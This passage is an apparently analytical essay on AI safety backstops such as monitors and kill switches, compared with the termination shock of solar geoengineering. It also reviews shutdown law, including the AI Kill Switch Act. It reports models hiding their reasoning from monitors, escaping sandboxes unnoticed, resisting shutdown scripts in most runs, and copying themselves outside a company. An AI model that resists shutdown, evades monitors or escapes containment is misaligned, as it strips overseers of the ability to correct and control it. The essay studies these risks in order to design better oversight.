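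Tang and Kemp (2021), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, call termination shock a latent risk, one that lies dormant until something else goes wrong. They doubt that governments would resume spraying promptly even if they could. As an example, they note that governments had not secured enough Covid-19 vaccine production, although three billion more doses would have been worth an estimated $17.4 trillion and cost at most $120 billion. They also doubt that the spare aircraft would survive whatever stopped the first fleet, since a severe solar storm or a nuclear war could damage the electronics of both.

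The probability of such an event is very uncertain. Tang and Kemp cite estimates from 0.46% to 20.3% for the chance of a large solar storm over roughly a decade. In one model they cite, the chance of an inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia is 0.9% a year, which would amount to about 36% over 50 years of spraying.

The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Parker and Irvine accept that a global calamity could force an end to the spraying, while Tang and Kemp think a severe shock would require both a global calamity and heavy reliance on spraying. They differ more over how sensibly governments would behave and how much warming governments would let the spraying hide. Tang and Kemp's pessimism about the amount of hidden warming seems justified, because countries are most likely to turn to geoengineering after failing to cut emissions. If the spraying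 then weakens emission cuts further, it also increases the warming that would return if it stopped.

### A monitor that hides a growing problem

Suppose an AI company replaces its model every year, and cases of serious misbehaviour double each time, from 1 a year to 2, 4, 8 and 16. A monitor that stops 90% of them leaves 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 harmful cases a year. If the monitor fails in the fifth generation, harmful cases jump from 1.6 a year to 16. Without the monitor, they would have passed 1.6 a year in the second generation, when the models were weaker and fewer people relied on them.

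Whether the monitor made things worse depends on what people would have done without it. They might have carried on despite the early harm, or it might have frightened them into holding misbehaviour at two cases a year. Jan Kulveit's objection to backstops relies on something like the second response. The table shows the total harm over all five generations. The last column assumes that each generation is more capable than the one before and so does twice as much damage per case.

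| What happens | Harmful cases over five generations | Total damage if cases get worse |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor, nobody responds | 31 | 341 |
| No monitor, people hold misbehaviour at 2 cases a year | 9 | 61 |
| Monitor works throughout | 3.1 | 34 |
| Monitor fails in the fifth generation | 17.5 | 265 |

If nobody would have responded to the early harm, the monitor is worth having even if it is certain to fail in the fifth generation. If people would have responded, the monitor reduces average damage only if its chance of failing in that generation is below 41%. If later cases also do more damage, the chance must be below 12%. A backstop that replaces an early warning therefore has to be more reliable when harm grows with the models' capabilities.

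This example also assumes that the company learns nothing from the cases it stops. The monitor would catch 0.9 cases in the first year, 1.8 in the second and 3.6 in the third, so the company could see the doubling in its own records. Outsiders would see only the harmful cases unless the company published those records. A company that kept count and increased its alignment work might never reach 16 cases, even if its monitor later failed.

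### The argument that safety measures make failure worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) take this worry further in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* and argue that safety measures in general may be dangerous. They present the argument as a puzzle because each step looks reasonable but the conclusion is hard to accept. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Giving it to her would be irresponsible, because the chalk will not prevent the fall but will help her climb higher first, so she may die instead of breaking a few bones.

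The argument about AI has four premises:

1. AI will eventually have a safety failure, which Cappelen and colleagues define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures increase how powerful we should expect AI to be at its first failure.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

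If all four are true, we should not adopt safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues do not apply this conclusion to sterilising surgical instruments or locking doors, because those precautions do not obviously make the dangers they guard against worse over time.

A small calculation shows how much depends on the first premise. Suppose a failure does 1 unit of damage in the first generation of AI, the damage doubles with each generation, and everyone stops after the first failure. If the chance of failure in each generation is p, the chance that the first failure comes in generation n is p × (1 − p)^(n − 1). The expected damage is the sum, over all generations, of this chance times the damage in that generation, 2^(n − 1).

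| Chance of failure in each generation | Expected damage if the danger lasts 5 generations | Expected damage if it lasts 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 5 |
| 20% | 3.2 | 36 |
| 5% | 1.3 | 34 |
| 0.5% | 0.15 | 4.9 |

If the danger lasts five generations, a weak safety measure that cuts the chance of failure from 50% to 20% makes matters worse, as Cappelen and colleagues would predict. A better one that cuts it to 5% reduces the expected damage by about half. Over ten generations, a measure has to cut the chance to about 0.5% to do any good. If the danger never ends, failure is certain in the long run and every delay increases the damage. Their argument is therefore strongest if nobody ever solves alignment. If researchers solve it, postponing failure for a few generations may be enough to prevent it.

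Optimists reject the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, and that the last improvements towards perfect safety are the hardest. An AI system could help to build defences, but the same abilities would make it more dangerous, and even a short period in which the danger outgrew the defences could be disastrous. These are good reasons to doubt that safety will be perfect forever, but they do not show that failure is certain within any particular period.

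Another reply is that we can limit the damage when a failure comes, like putting a net under the climber. Most backstops are meant to do this, so they challenge the second premise. Cappelen and colleagues think that such measures face the same obstacles, and that repairing damage is harder than causing it. They add that these measures could make the timing of failure less predictable. Suppose a failure in the first generation does 1 unit of damage, and the damage doubles each generation. A failure certain to come in the third generation does 4 units. One equally likely to come in the first or the fifth does 8.5 units on average, although the average timing is the same.

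They concede that although handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher, she could also grab them to slow her fall, so the higher fall might do less harm. A backstop such as a monitor that can stop a model partway through an attack is more like a handle than like chalk, as long as it still works on the more powerful model.

The remaining replies concern more than the damage from the first failure. AI might do enough good before a disaster to outweigh it, or people might learn more from a serious failure than from a mild one. Cappelen and colleagues also imagine a terrorist who will attack a village, then a town and then a city, when only the village can be saved. They agree that saving it is plainly right, even though this makes the first successful attack larger, but point out that an early AI disaster, unlike the attack on the village, might make later disasters less likely.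 They also suggest that AI that looks safe could attract more investment and make the final disaster happen sooner.

The village example shows that the argument's weakest part is its focus on the first failure. In the monitoring example, delaying serious harm until the fifth generation still reduces total damage if nobody would have responded to the earlier cases. Delay does harm only if an early failure would have changed what people did. The 2026 breach of Hugging Face gives some support to both sides. It led OpenAI to pause part of its training for two weeks and improve its safeguards, but the company kept developing more powerful models.

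The argument applies to alignment work as well as to backstops. By the same reasoning, alignment work that delays failure without preventing it makes the eventual failure more damaging. The argument is therefore no reason to move money from monitoring to alignment. It better supports limits on AI development itself, and Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some kinds of research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences.

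### Monitors that weaken as models improve

A monitor may gradually become less effective. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warned that developers might lose the ability to spot misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. They recommended monitoring this reasoning alongside other safety methods, and asked developers to consider how their choices might make it harder to monitor.

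Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, took up the same question in May 2026. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduced a report, based on 25 expert interviews, on how oversight might get worse. By December the institute had test results, and *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) added in the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some were weakening faster than they had anticipated.

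One reason is that models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The hardest problems earlier models had solved this way would take about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving things out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to. They escaped weak simulated sandboxes more often than earlier models did without alerting a monitor that could see only their actions.

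These tests do not give a catch rate for ordinary use, because the researchers told the models to hide information or escape. 凤凰网科技 reports that one of the models most successful at escaping refused to try in 64% of its runs. The monitor also caught almost all escapes that required the most complicated steps. The results are better evidence that catch rates may be falling than of how low the rates are.

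In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI measured how well models could reason without writing anything down and how well they could control what they wrote. Models that had become better at predicting text in their initial training were also better at unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models could increase a model's control over what it wrote. Wang and colleagues call these measures imperfect but conclude that written reasoning will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. Some methods that make models more useful may therefore weaken the monitors that OpenAI extended after the breach.

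A gradual decline need not cause a shock if the company notices it, because the company could add other safeguards or hold back its next model, much as a government could phase out spraying over decades. But a falling catch rate can look like an improvement in alignment. In the doubling example, the monitor catches 7.2 of the 8 cases in the fourth generation. If it catches only half of the 16 cases in the fifth, the number in the company's log rises only slightly, from 7.2 to 8, while the harmful cases the monitor misses rise tenfold, from 0.8 to 8. A company that looked only at its log might conclude that misbehaviour had almost stopped growing and that it could safely do less alignment work.

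### When the shutdown does the damage

Using an AI backstop could itself cause a shock, because people may depend on the system that has to be shut down, whereas with geoengineering the shock comes from losing the backstop. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that AI agents may work in critical national infrastructure and financial services. A hospital, for instance, might let an AI system schedule operations and check prescriptions. A few years later, the staff who used to do this by hand may have left, so switching the system off would delay treatment even if the switch worked. A firm might be unable to pay its suppliers, and an army might lose the system that tracks incoming missiles.

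A government with the legal power to order a shutdown would still have to weigh the damage the shutdown would do. Suppose a serious failure would do 10,000 units of damage. When few people use the system, turning it off does 10 units of damage, so a shutdown is worthwhile if the chance of failure is above 0.1%. Once hospitals and firms rely on it, turning it off does 1,000 units of damage, and the chance of failure has to be above 10%. If investigators then found a 5% chance of failure, officials would leave the system running, although they would have shut it down when few people used it.

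The switch itself is unchanged, but it now catches a smaller share of failures. A developer that set its alignment budget when the system was new would be relying on an outdated estimate of that share. If it had also cut alignment work because it trusted the switch, it would be more likely to need the switch just as using it became more expensive.

Parker and Irvine's conditions for a shock apply here too. A shutdown does less damage if few people depend on the system, if they have time to prepare, or if another service can soon replace it. But slow withdrawal is much riskier with a misaligned AI system than with geoengineering, because the system could cause a disaster while it is still running. If the chance of that is 1% each day, the chance over a 30-day withdrawal is about 26%.

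### Where restarting the backstop does not help

Resuming the spraying works only if somebody notices the interruption, the damage takes time to arrive, and the spare equipment doesn't share the original fault. Some failures of AI backstops meet these conditions. If a monitor's server crashes, the company can pause its agents until the monitor is running again, but only if its customers can manage without them for a while. Geoengineering lacks this advantage, since nobody can pause the greenhouse gases already in the air.

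If a model has learned to evade the monitor, restarting the monitor won't help. Adding a second monitor may not help much either, because it may miss the same failures. Two monitors that each miss 10% of failures would together miss only 1% if their mistakes were independent. But suppose both read the model's written reasoning, and in half of the cases each one misses, the model has written nothing suspicious. At least 5% of failures would then get past both. A monitor that looks only at actions would not have this weakness, but AISI says other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

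Restarting a monitor also does nothing about damage that has already spread. If a model has copied itself to machines outside the company, a restarted monitor on the company's own servers will not detect the copies. The company may not know it needs to act, because a model that has evaded its monitor may leave no obvious sign.

Restarting after a shutdown would mean turning the suspect model back on, so the hospital would need a replacement, such as an older model or enough staff to do the work by hand. The older model might have the same fault if the company had trained it in a similar way, and the hospital could not hire and train staff in an afternoon. Patients could come to harm within hours, so any replacement would have to be ready before the shutdown.

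## Designing a backstop that keeps alignment work going

A hospital that keeps an older AI model on standby can get through a shutdown of its main system, but the standby gives that system's developer no reason to keep working on alignment. The backstop's design can give the developer a reason. Seven design choices could help, though all have drawbacks and a determined developer could get around most of them.

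### Separate evidence of alignment

The toy developer cuts its alignment work because it cares only about residual risk, which a backstop lowers just as well. A regulator, or the company's own safety framework, can prevent this by also limiting how often the model may fail before the backstop steps in. If the limit is 2%, a developer on the exponential curve must do at least ln 50 ≈ 3.91 units of alignment work, however good its monitor is. With a monitor that catches 90% of failures, the residual risk would then be 0.2% instead of 1%.

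McLaren's separate targets for carbon removal and emission cuts follow the same logic. The policy scholar Edward Parson suggested in 2014 that governments might bargain over solar geoengineering and emission cuts together, so that the prospect of one strengthened the case for the other. He thought this would be hard if they saved geoengineering for an emergency, and easier if they started it early and at a low level alongside deep emission cuts. The same is probably true of AI. A monitor that runs every day gives a regulator regular occasions to ask for evidence of alignment, whereas a power to shut systems down may go unused for years.

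The 2% limit raises the developer's total cost, including its expected loss, from 3.30 to 4.11. It could also prevent the use of a poorly aligned model for a narrow job, such as checking code on an isolated machine, even when a strong monitor would make that use safe enough.

The requirement fails if the evidence doesn't separate the model's behaviour from the monitor's performance. Counting only the harm that gets past the monitor measures both at once. Switching the monitor off for the test would separate them, but this is dangerous, as OpenAI had its usual safeguards off when its models escaped in July 2026. It is safer to leave the monitor on, count every attempt it blocks as a failure of the model, and have reviewers check a sample of the actions it let pass. Even then, a model that recognises the test may behave well until the test ends.

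### A charge when the backstop fires

Insurers discourage carelessness by making the customer pay the first part of each loss, called the deductible. A shopkeeper with a $500 deductible has a reason to lock the door even though the insurer covers everything above that. Central banks do something similar when they rescue banks that have run short of cash. Since Walter Bagehot's *Lombard Street* (1873), economists have advised central banks to lend freely to sound banks in a panic, but at a high interest rate, so that a bank borrows only when it has to.

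An AI developer could likewise pay a charge each time its backstop stops an alignment failure. Suppose the backstop catches 90% of failures and the charge is 20, a fifth of what an uncaught failure costs the developer. A failure then costs 100 one time in ten and 20 the other nine times, which averages 10 + 18, or 28. The developer now wants the smallest possible value of:

a + 28 × e^(−a)

The developer stops adding alignment work when 28 × e^(−a) = 1, so a = ln 28, or 3.33 units of work. The chance of a failure is then 1/28, or 3.6%, and a tenth of failures get past the backstop, so the residual risk is 0.36%. Without the charge, the developer did 2.30 units of work and the residual risk was 1%.

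| Charge per caught failure | Alignment work | Failure chance | Residual risk | Developer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.30 | 10% | 1% | 3.30 |
| 20 | 3.33 | 3.6% | 0.36% | 4.33 |
| 50 | 4.01 | 1.8% | 0.18% | 5.01 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 1% | 0.1% | 5.61 |

On the 1/(1 + a) curve, a charge of 20 also raises effort from 2.16 to 4.29 units and lowers the residual risk from 3.2% to 1.9%.

A charge of 100 brings back all the work the developer did before it had a backstop, because the developer then loses the same amount from a failure whether or not the backstop catches it. If the charge is above 100, the developer would rather have no backstop. A regulator that lets companies choose their own monitoring therefore has to keep the charge below what they would lose from an uncaught failure.

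The charge also makes some systems unprofitable. That is a loss if the systems are safe, but useful if the developer would have released them only because outsiders bear most of the risk. False alarms are a more practical problem. If the developer paid for every alarm, it would want a monitor that rarely raised one, so the charge should apply only to failures that investigators have confirmed.

### Why charges might reward concealment

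A developer can also avoid the charge by not reporting caught failures. If it can safely hide all of them, its effort falls back to 2.30 units, and outsiders lose records in which they might have seen a warning.

A company might even prefer a worse monitor. Suppose it is charged 20 for each failure the monitor catches and loses 100 for each one the monitor misses. Catching a failure then normally saves it 80. But if the damage falls on strangers, and investigators trace only one missed failure in ten back to the company, a missed failure costs the company 10 on average, which is less than the charge for a caught one.

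Banks similarly avoided the US Federal Reserve's ordinary emergency loans for fear of looking weak, which is partly why the Fed began auctioning loans in late 2007.

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department gave AI companies a reason to worry about disclosure when it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic said the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. Because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, it shut both models down for everyone for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called the legal authority for the order plausible but the facts murky.

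Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) warns that companies may be less open about vulnerabilities if the government responds with recalls. Amazon's researchers found this flaw, so the episode does not show what happens to a company that reports its own flaws. Other companies could still conclude that it is safer not to look for flaws in their models.

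Hiding a failure should cost a developer more than reporting it. A developer that cares only about money will report if the charge is smaller than the penalty for hiding multiplied by the chance of discovery. If one hidden failure in five is discovered, a charge of 20 needs a penalty above 100. If only one in fifty is discovered, the penalty has to exceed 1,000, which the company may be unable to pay. A charge of 5 is easier to enforce, because the penalty only has to exceed 25 when one in five is discovered. This smaller charge still raises effort to 2.67 units and lowers the residual risk to 0.69%.

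Regulators can also make hidden failures more likely to be discovered. They could have the monitor send a copy of its log straight to an auditor, or protect employees who report hidden failures. An auditor could secretly stage 20 failures and see whether the company reports them. If the company reports all 20, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the company hides no more than 14% of failures, as long as it can't tell the staged ones from the real ones.

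The charge could also depend on how often the model fails an inspector's tests, much as a fire insurer might set a premium after inspecting the wiring. The company would then save nothing by hiding incidents, though it would have more reason to make the model look good in tests. Concealment is therefore a strong objection to a large charge that depends on the company's own reports, but a much weaker one to a small charge backed by audited logs.

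### Credit only for a tested catch rate

The largest losses in the toy model came from developers that overrated their backstops. A safety framework can limit overrating by relying only on the catch rate that independent testers have demonstrated for a monitor, and by using the low end of the range that fits their results.

Suppose testers stage 100 failures and the monitor stops 90. The true catch rate could plausibly be between about 83% and 94%. A developer credited with the low end, 83%, does 2.83 units of alignment work. The residual risk is then 1% if the true rate is 83%, which is no worse than with no backstop, and 0.59% if the true rate is 90%. If the monitor stopped 9 failures out of 10, the developer would get much less credit, because the range would start at about 60%. Showing a catch rate of 99% would require the monitor to stop about 300 staged failures without missing one.

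Realistic failures are expensive to stage, and the testers need access to the model and the monitor. Rasser thinks the United States has no trusted, standard process for evaluating the security risks of the most advanced models, so somebody would have to build one. The testers should also keep their test cases secret so that the company can't tune its monitor to them.

The range accounts for chance but not for a badly designed test. If the staged failures are easier to catch than real ones, a larger test only makes the wrong figure look more precise. Small details of a test can matter a great deal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an example in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. The three most capable models,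 o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time.

Adding an instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate of resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, none of them resisted. The same command might therefore fail nine times in ten or never, depending on a sentence or two in the instructions. Thorstad thinks the results are weak evidence that a model would resist shutdown when a catastrophe was at stake, partly because nothing in the task could do serious harm. For the same reason, even a model that complied every time in the test would provide only weak evidence that it would comply in a catastrophe.

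### A search for the cause of every alarm

A monitor that makes alignment work twice as effective halves the residual risk in the toy model, but only if somebody uses its records. A company can require this by keeping each confirmed alarm open until staff find what in the model's training or surroundings caused the behaviour, or explain in writing why they could not. Such a rule might have helped OpenAI act on the odd behaviour one of its teams noticed in May 2026.

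The main burden is staff time. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day and ten of them are dangerous. A monitor that catches nine of the ten but also flags one in a thousand harmless actions would raise about 1,009 alarms a day, of which fewer than 1% are real. Staff couldn't spend a day on each alarm, so they would have to close the false ones quickly, group the real ones by type and investigate one or two from each group in depth.

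A company in a hurry can clear an alarm more easily by training the model until the alarm stops. This may remove the behaviour or teach the model to continue it without triggering the monitor. The company can check by testing the retrained model with a second monitor that wasn't used in the training.

A regulator could encourage these investigations by refunding part of the charge for a caught failure once the developer publishes the cause. The refund should be only partial because it reduces what the developer pays for the failure.

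### Safeguards that fail together

Several weak safeguards can together provide excellent protection if they fail at different times. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time, where disaster requires all ten to fail at once. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, it is 10%, the same as with a single technique.

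Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques with seven general conditions that might defeat them. Two of these conditions are a sudden jump in what AI can do and a developer's unwillingness to make sacrifices for safety, such as accepting a less capable product. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many weaknesses, though some differ usefully from the rest. They did not analyze monitoring, but both of these conditions could defeat a monitor too. For example, a company in a hurry may skimp on monitoring and alignment at the same time.

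The toy model assumes that a backstop catches the same share of failures however much alignment work the developer does. That assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose a model would fail 100 times without any alignment work. In 80 cases it blunders openly, and a monitor catches 95% of these. In the other 20 it deceives its users, and the monitor catches half. So 14 failures get through, a catch rate of 86%. Alignment training then removes 90% of the blunders and none of the deception. Of the 28 failures that remain, about 10 get through, so the catch rate has fallen to 63%. A developer that still assumed 86% would expect only about four to get through.

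Developers should therefore look for a backstop that catches what their alignment methods miss, even if its overall score is lower. Likewise, if one monitor misses 10% of failures, adding a second that misses 20% but makes unrelated mistakes leaves only 2% uncaught, compared with 5% or more for the two overlapping monitors in the earlier example. Dung and Mai similarly recommend that research often favour techniques with unusual weaknesses over more reliable ones that fail when the others do. They also suggest keeping some methods in reserve in case conditions change.

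A shutdown command that relies on the model's obedience may fail when it is most needed, because a model whose alignment has failed may not obey. Cutting the power or blocking the passwords the model needs doesn't depend on its cooperation.

Researchers can look for overlap by running deliberately misaligned models through both safeguards and counting the cases that both miss. If each safeguard misses 10% independently, about ten cases in a thousand should get past both, so a count of fifty would be a clear warning of overlap. But this test covers only the kinds of failure researchers know how to create, and Dung and Mai acknowledge that nobody can be certain how techniques will fail in new circumstances.

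### Expiry dates and rehearsals

A monitor's catch rate may fall as models improve, so a developer's credit for it should expire with each new model, or after perhaps six months, unless the monitor passes the test again. The monitor would keep running after the credit expired, but until it passed again, the developer could not count on it when deciding how much alignment work was enough.

Some engineers would build the expiry date into hardware. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that work only with a valid authorisation, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Officials would then have to decide repeatedly to let a system continue, rather than needing the courage to stop it. But a clerical error could turn off a hospital's system when there was no danger. Renewal could also become routine, since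 few officials would want to let an authorisation lapse for a product that seemed to be working.

A company should rehearse losing its monitor as well as losing its model. It can switch the monitor off without warning and see whether its agents pause within minutes, as they should. It can also shut the model down for an hour and see whether its customers' staff, or an older model, can take over. These drills are less disruptive when the company can shut off only part of the system. Salesforce's MuleSoft, for example, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop a single request, one agent or a customer's entire account, according to Axios.

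Rehearsals keep a shutdown practical even as people come to depend on AI systems. In the earlier example, officials needed a 10% chance of failure before shutting down a system that hospitals and firms rely on. If rehearsals cut the damage from a shutdown to a tenth, officials could act on a 1% chance.

The drills interrupt real work and could hurt somebody, so the first ones should be short and take place at quiet times. But an hour's practice can't show what happens on the tenth day of a shutdown. Every customer of the two Anthropic models went through the 18-day shutdown in June, and a regulator could learn a good deal by asking them how they managed.

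### A description with its limits

The experiments on solar geoengineering found the clearest complacency when the text presented it as a major solution. An honest description of a monitor would state its limits in the same sentence as its success, because a journalist or minister repeating the claim is likely to leave out a caveat that appears further down. For example, a company could write that its monitor stopped 90 of 100 staged attacks on the company's own servers, has not been tested against attacks on customers, and does not change the model's aims.

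Being open about a monitor's gaps makes a product harder to sell. It could also help hackers, or a misaligned model, find those gaps, so the company should publish the test results and the kinds of failure tested, but not the monitor's exact method.

Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act have described it in different ways. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network said in Congressman Ted Lieu's announcement that "brakes are the reason cars go fast." Beall expects developers with shutdown controls to release products faster and enter markets where more is at stake. He may well be right, but a developer that does this gives up some of the added safety for speed. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, called the bill a great step but added that more work is needed to address the risk of human extinction.

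Describing a backstop's limits carefully is the cheapest of the seven choices and probably the weakest. Merk and Wagner's advertisements had mixed results even when they warned readers not to let geoengineering distract them. A careful description also does little to restrain a company that already understands the limits and expects other people to bear the damage.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

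Lieu and Moran's bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), puts some of these choices into practice. It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices. The company must offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts personal, academic and non-commercial uses. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would update these definitions within 90 days and then every year.

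The revenue test may leave a gap. A new model has no revenue from the previous year, so the law might not apply to the newest and most capable system until it had been on sale for some time, unless CISA treats successive models as one technology. The law would also not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a system from running, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary of Homeland Security must consider also requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities, or moving its work to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

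Four kinds of event outside structured testing count as a "covered incident":

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

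A company would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning about it. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that an incident had occurred, the Secretary could order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, notify users and confirm that it had complied, and inspectors would then verify its compliance. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider or 60 days to go to a federal appeals court, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order.

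The bill might not cover the Hugging Face breach, which its sponsors cite as a reason for it, because the bill excludes testing and the breach began in a test. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach also involved a model OpenAI had not released. One could argue that the test ended once the agents were attacking a real company, since the bill defines red-teaming, one kind of structured testing, as taking place in a controlled environment.

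In late November 2026, the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had reported in September that consensus was hard to reach and that Trump still opposed regulation.

### Insurance or a penalty on poor alignment

The bill's fines enforce the backstop rather than punish poor alignment. A company could pay up to $2 million a day for lacking the required switch or failing to report an incident, and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, but it would pay nothing for the incident itself. Even the larger fine is less than the average daily earnings of a system that earns more than $7.3 billion a year, although the Attorney General could also take the company to court.

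A shutdown would still cost the company sales. If a unit in the toy model is $10 million, a charge of 20 is $200 million, about what a system earning $4 billion a year would lose in sales during an 18-day shutdown. Ignoring savings on running costs, a developer that expected a shutdown order of that length after every caught failure would do about as much extra alignment work as it would under the charge. If it expected an order after only one in ten caught failures, the average charge would be 2. Its effort would rise only from 2.30 to 2.47 units, and the residual risk would fall from 1% to 0.85%.

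The threat of a shutdown may also discourage companies from looking for the failures that alignment researchers most need to see. A company that found its model had hidden something from its monitor would have 15 days to report it, and the report could lead to a shutdown. A company that never looked would have nothing to report. The bill directs the Secretary to consider good faith and voluntary disclosure when setting a fine, and it exempts companies' reports from freedom of information laws. But neither provision makes a shutdown less likely for a company that comes forward.

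| Design choice | What the bill contains | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate evidence of alignment | Nothing | Any requirement for alignment |
| A charge for caught failures | Lost sales during a shutdown | A charge for the incident itself |
| A tested catch rate | Inspection after an order | A required test beforehand |
| A search for the cause | Incident reports and preserved records | A duty to find the cause |
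| Safeguards that fail separately | Sabotage of a shutdown counts as an incident | A rule that the switch must work without the model's cooperation |
| Expiry and rehearsal | Annual rule updates, with backups as an option | Drills, and conditions for ending an order |
| A description with its limits | Reports to Congress after each order | A published estimate of how often the switch would work |

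As drafted, the bill would act mainly as insurance for the public, with a small and unpredictable penalty for the developer. CISA's rules could fill some of the gaps, for example by requiring drills. The most useful change for alignment would be to specify how an order ends. The June dispute ended in a private settlement that left no published standard for restoring a model, according to the Center for Data Innovation. If a company had to find the cause of an incident and show that it had corrected it before switching the system back on, it would lose money each day until it did so, which would give it a reason to do alignment research.

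### Whether anyone would use the power

Both the protection and the penalty depend on someone being willing to order a shutdown. The bill addresses the commercial reluctance that Vermeer described to Hall by letting officials overrule the company. Officials lose less from a shutdown than the company does, although they would be criticized for turning off a popular product by mistake.

The order to Anthropic shows that American officials are willing to act quickly. But that case concerned people bypassing a model's safeguards, and officials may be slower to act on subtler signs of misalignment. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's argument that the United States has enormous power over the most advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it.

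Frazier and Lisa Klaassen asked in Lawfare who decides, what they turn off and when. The bill would answer part of that question by having the Secretary of Homeland Security decide, for a defined class of systems, after an incident. It does not specify how certain the Secretary must be, and its definition of a loss-of-control scenario, read literally, could cover a coding agent that cheats on a minor task. If officials could find a covered incident almost every week, developers would have little idea which ones would bring an order. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that these controls depend on companies deciding in advance how they will respond. The controls also depend on officials deciding in advance, and officials could publish examples of incidents that would lead them to slow a system down or to stop it.

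An opinion piece in CyberScoop objects to the switch itself, arguing that the bill would weaken systems that need to be extremely secure and that foreign governments may avoid American AI agents if Washington can turn them off. The security worry is reasonable, since a hacker who gained control of the switch could cut off every hospital that used the system. This risk is a reason to limit and protect access to the switch, but it has little to do with how much alignment work developers do.

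The British government turned down a similar power in September 2026. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, had proposed letting ministers order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them, during an AI emergency, according to ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones called for comparable powers in the House of Lords as a "vital safety net". The Cabinet Office replied that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", according to *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (Lloyd, 2026). It reasoned that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to BBC reporting relayed in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

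That is a good argument against relying on such a power, because a model running in Virginia could still attack a hospital in Leeds. It is a weaker argument against having the power at all, since some dangerous systems may run in British data centres, where an order would work. The refusal at least means that developers can't cite a new British backstop as a reason to do less alignment work. But it also leaves Britain dependent on the companies' own switches and, if Lieu's bill passes, on a decision in Washington.
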